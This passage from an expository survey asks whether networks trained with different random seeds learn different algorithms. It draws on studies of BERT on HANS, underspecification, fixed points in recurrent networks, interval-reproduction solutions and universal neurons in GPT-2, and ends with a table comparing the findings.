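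The scores before the final decision would distinguish the two failing networks. Reversing the roles lowers the score from 1.9 to 0.1 when w is 0.9, and leaves it at 1 when w is 0. HANS accuracy depends only on the final decision, so it cannot be used to tell which kind of failure a copy has. Juneja and colleagues found their connected clusters among these same 100 copies. They observed that members of the better cluster near its edge behave a little more like the worse cluster. A varying weight explains this gradual change more easily than two separate algorithms do.

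On passives, every copy accepted at least 99% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, and at least 96% of the pairs in which it doesn't. So the copies all fail in the same way, despite their other differences.

Models newer than BERT did better on HANS. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports overall scores of 80% to 82% for RoBERTa-large, with a standard deviation of one point or less over three runs. McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies averaged about 57% if the six main categories count equally. But three runs are too few to reveal a wide range. The overall score also includes the pairs whose second sentence does follow from the first, which are mostly easy, so a model can score 80% and still make many errors on the misleading half.

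### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named this general pattern underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. When these models behave differently on other data, an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which behaviour the user gets. They also repeated the HANS experiment and found that the pretraining seed affects the results too.

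Their simplest example has no neural network in it. A standard model of an epidemic describes the number of infected people, I, by

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where N is the population, S the number still susceptible, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start S is nearly equal to N, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference and nothing else about β and D.

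In a simple epidemic model, infections initially grow at a rate of 0.2 a day whether the transmission rate β is 0.3 and the infectious period D is 10 days, or β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. The two settings fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first and 4.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Few people would call the two settings different algorithms, since they use the same equations.

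Another of their examples involves scores that predict a trait from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together so often that any one of them can stand in for the others. The researchers built 1,000 linear scores that used different stand-ins, trained them on mostly British people and tested them on both British and non-British people. The scores did about equally well on the British test data, but a score's performance there was only weakly related to its performance on non-British people, with a rank correlation of 0.135. All the scores compute a weighted sum, but they use different variants. This difference is substantive only if the description of the mechanism includes which inputs it uses.

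D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings, two networks gave different labels to 50.9% of the pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Their accuracy on ObjectNet was 25.9%. Networks with that accuracy but unrelated errors would disagree on about 93% of the pictures, so these networks still have a lot in common.

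In medicine, differences between seeds could affect patients. Ten eye-disease classifiers differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, and their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them gave about equally reliable probabilities for images from the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed on the fifth type.

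D'Amour and colleagues checked that such variation was large, hard to predict from ordinary accuracy, and too systematic to be noise. These checks show that the models differ, but not that they take different steps. They also mathematically analyzed networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed, while training finds the best weights for the second. A different random first layer is enough to make two such networks respond differently to the same change in inputs. For any one of these networks, some small shift of the inputs triples its error but hardly affects another with a different first layer, even though both were built and fitted in the same way.

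Different behaviour on new inputs is therefore evidence of different algorithms only if no single algorithm could produce both behaviours, whatever its constants. A method that ignores word order could not match the behaviour of the best BERT copies with any choice of constants. We have no candidate algorithm to test for the classifiers given pixelated pictures, so we can learn little about how they work from the spread in their accuracy.

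### Fixed points

Recurrent networks offer better evidence, because researchers can describe what they do over time without referring to particular units. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of activations, its state, from each step to the next. In the plainest kind, called "vanilla", the state changes by the rule

h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b),

where h is the state, x the input, W_h and W_x are weight matrices and b is a list of biases.

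A fixed point is a state that the network stays in while the input is constant. It is stable if the network returns to it after a small push. A single unit with no input and the rule h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1)) has fixed points at 0 and roughly ±0.96. It moves towards 0.96 from any positive state and towards −0.96 from any negative state, so it can store one yes-or-no fact. If the weight is 0.5 instead of 2, the only fixed point is 0, and the unit loses the fact as its state decays to 0.

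Reordering the units of a recurrent network reorders the entries of each fixed point and leaves their number alone. The same is true of a much larger class of changes. Let F be the rule that updates the state, and describe each state h by new coordinates u = φ(h), where φ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. In these coordinates the rule is G(u) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(u))), so if h* is a fixed point of F,

G(φ(h*)) = φ(F(h*)) = φ(h*).

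The fixed points of F and G correspond one to one. Paths between fixed points also carry over, so a stable point stays stable. For example, u = h + h³ moves the outer fixed points of the one-unit network from ±0.96 to about ±1.84, but there are still three fixed points and the outer two are still stable.

This comparison can treat two networks as the same even when no weight symmetry turns one into the other. For example, units with weights 2 and 3 both have three fixed points. The comparison is therefore useful for anyone who wants to disregard small differences in constants.

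Comparing networks by their number of fixed points also has a weakness. If we add a second unit with the rule v_t = tanh(2v_(t−1)) and no connection to the first unit or to the output, the output stays the same, but the network now has 3 × 3 = 9 fixed points. Two networks with different numbers of fixed points may therefore differ only in a part that doesn't affect the output, so a researcher has to check which fixed points each network visits and uses.

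### Shared fixed points, different geometry

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two non-linear functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 seeds each.

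One task was to remember the last non-zero signal on each of three channels. These signals were either −1 or 1, so there were eight possible combinations, and a typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state to the correct corner after a new signal. To compare networks, the researchers nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and made a graph of which fixed points led to which.

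The graphs were very similar across architectures, but the geometry differed. When networks were compared by how well a linear map can line up their activations, they grouped by architecture and by non-linear function. On a task where networks had to add up one of two noisy signals, a trained and an untrained network could even be more alike by this measure than two trained networks with different non-linear functions.

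The agreement between graphs is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the method can compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number. The discarded networks made up less than 10% of the total, but they most likely included any whose fixed points were arranged differently. On the adding task, the fixed points also varied somewhat with the non-linear function, and the more elaborate architectures spread the sum over many directions, while vanilla networks kept it in one.

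### One timer or two

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three tasks. In one task, interval reproduction, the network receives a Ready signal and then a Set signal, and must produce a Go signal after waiting as long as the gap between Ready and Set. The delays in training were between 20 and 50 steps.

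The paper describes two networks that solve this in different ways. One uses the same path through its states for both delays. In an idealized version, Ready starts a countdown from 50. If Set arrives after 40 steps, the countdown has reached 10, and Set moves it back to 40. The other network times the two delays in separate regions of its state space.

These methods predict different behaviour when Set is very late. As predicted, the network with one countdown reaches the end and produces Go without waiting for Set. The other network cycles through the same states indefinitely, which is called a limit cycle.

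No reordering or smooth change of coordinates can explain this contrast, because a reversible map cannot merge two separate paths into one. It is also hard to describe the two networks as using one method with different constants, since one reuses a timer and the other has two. Of the findings about ordinary training considered here, this is the strongest candidate for a difference in algorithm.

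Turner and colleagues sorted all 400 networks by reducing each one to a small graph. States belong to the same node if they give the same output and respond alike to inputs, so the graph doesn't depend on the order of the units or the choice of coordinates. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks. But the two most common types behave similarly during the trained intervals and differ only in what happens after the Go signal. Counting the four graphs as four ways to do the task therefore overstates the differences if the task ends with that signal.

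In another task, networks had to report which of two pulses was stronger. Some networks stored the strength of the first pulse at a nearly fixed point and others in a limit cycle. Both methods worked during training, even though the second pulse could arrive at any stage of the cycle.

Turner and colleagues think the conflict with the 2019 result is only apparent, because they used different tasks and tested their networks on unexpected inputs. They suggest that a network has less freedom when it must give an informative output at every step, as in the earlier tasks, than when only the final answer counts. When they repeated the adding task, the networks differed in degree but not in kind.

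They also trained 10,000 networks of two units to move from one given state to another in a fixed time. Some stopped near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and some passed it once and then faded to zero. Part of the set of solutions is continuous, and the type of dynamics changes along it, so a small change in the weights can change a network's type while it still does the task. In the epidemic model, by contrast, all the solutions form one continuous family with the same type of dynamics.

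*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looked for solutions that training usually misses by penalizing a network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of networks trained earlier. A reordered or rotated copy of an earlier network would be perfectly predictable, so the penalty excludes it. The resulting networks worked without fixed points and stored what they had to remember in continually changing patterns of activity. Some did better than ordinary solutions on difficult, unfamiliar inputs. Ordinary networks are therefore similar partly because training tends to find the same kind of solution, even though these tasks have others.

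### Measuring the spread

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what makes solutions more or less alike. "Degeneracy" is a term from biology for different structures that do the same job. They trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks, 50 for each condition, and measured the spread at three levels:

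- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in one task, and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity in an enlarged state space and measured the distance between rules after the best rotation or reflection.
- For weights, they measured the distance between recurrent weight matrices after the best reordering, min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖.

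The table gives the effect of four factors. Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with.

| An increase in | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Network size, with feature learning held constant | Falls | Falls | Falls |
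| Penalties that favour sparse or simple weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The first row supports a conjecture by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. It also shows that comparing weights can be misleading, since the networks trained on harder tasks had less similar weights but more similar dynamics.

Some of the spread in weights may still be trivial. The units use tanh, so a unit's sign can be flipped in the weights without changing the function the network computes, but the distance corrects only for the order of the units. If two units are connected to each other by weights of 1, flipping one unit changes both weights to −1. Reordering the units can't undo this, so the measured distance between the two networks is about 2.8 even though they compute the same function. The distance these flips add grows with the size of the weights. Harder tasks moved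 the weights further from their starting values, so flips could account for part of the rise in distance.

The other measures also miss some differences. Two networks that make different mistakes of the same average size add nothing to the measured spread in behaviour. The average distance between networks does not show how many mechanisms they use. Suppose 50 networks use two mechanisms, and the distance between two networks is 1 if their mechanisms differ and 0 otherwise. The average distance is 0.51 if 25 networks use each mechanism, but 0.18 if 45 use one and 5 use the other, so it can fall by almost two thirds while both mechanisms remain. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution to future work.

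### Do the same units come back?

We have no comparably simple picture of the dynamics of image classifiers and language models, so researchers have asked whether the same units or features reappear with a new seed. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues paired units from separately trained image classifiers by how closely their activations correlated. Only some units had a good match in the other networks. However, small groups of units often covered the same set of directions in two networks even when the individual units did not match.

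In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search in language models. They used 100 million tokens of text to compare the feed-forward units of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1% to 5% of the units consistently had a close counterpart in the other models.

Weight symmetries do not explain why the figure is so low. The search compared every possible pair of units, so their order made no difference, and correlation ignores their scale. Feed-forward units cannot be rotated without changing the function the network computes.

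The missing features may still be present as combinations of units, as ReLU(−x) is in h, one of the two small networks for |x|. But searching for combinations is likely to produce false positives, because with enough units a weighted sum can imitate many features that the network never uses. The high similarity that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found between trained and untrained networks is a reason for caution. A feature is part of the mechanism only if later layers respond to it, so the researcher also has to change the combination and check that the output changes as expected.

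Sparse dictionaries are an automatic way to search for such combinations, but Bushnaq et al. (2026) and Peng et al. (2026) found that two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features. So if a feature appears in one network's dictionary but not in another's, the second network may still have that feature.

Groups of units can also recur across networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, but in most runs the units that produced the slow theta rhythm remained a relatively independent group. The proportion of single units that recur would not reveal this kind of regularity, so it is a poor estimate of how much two networks share. The fact that 95% or more of GPT-2 units have no counterpart is therefore not evidence that 95% of the computation differs.

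### The findings compared

| Finding | Symmetry removed | What remained | How strongly it points to a different algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT copies on HANS (McCoy and colleagues) | None needed, since no weight symmetry affects outputs | 0% to 66% accuracy on swapped subjects and objects | Moderately: the best copies must use word order, but the worst may only give it too little weight |
| Classifiers on altered or unfamiliar pictures (D'Amour and colleagues) | None needed | Much wider spread in accuracy than on ordinary pictures | Weakly: different constants could produce it |
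| Recurrent networks of several architectures (Maheswaranathan and colleagues) | Linear maps for geometry, smooth changes of coordinates for fixed points | Different geometry, mostly the same fixed points | Weakly: the shared fixed points suggest one algorithm per task |
| Interval reproduction (Turner and colleagues) | Reordering and changes of coordinates | Four types covering 93% of networks | Strongly for one timer against two, weakly for types that differ only after Go |
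| Solutions without fixed points (*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*) | Linear maps | Memory in continually changing activity | Strongly, but training needed a special penalty to find them |
| Spread across 3,400 networks (Huang and colleagues) | Reordering for weights, rotation and reflection for dynamics | Weights and dynamics that can spread in opposite directions | Weakly: an average distance does not count algorithms |
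| Rhythm switching (*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*) | Reordering, when the comparison is between groups of units | Several internal structures, with one group largely preserved | Weakly: a different structure can carry out the same steps |
| Units in image classifiers (Li and colleagues) | Reordering and rescaling | Some units without partners, though groups often covered the same directions | Weakly: many features may be present as combinations |
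| Units in GPT-2 (Gurnee and colleagues) | Reordering and rescaling | At least 95% of units without a consistent counterpart | Weakly, for the same reason |
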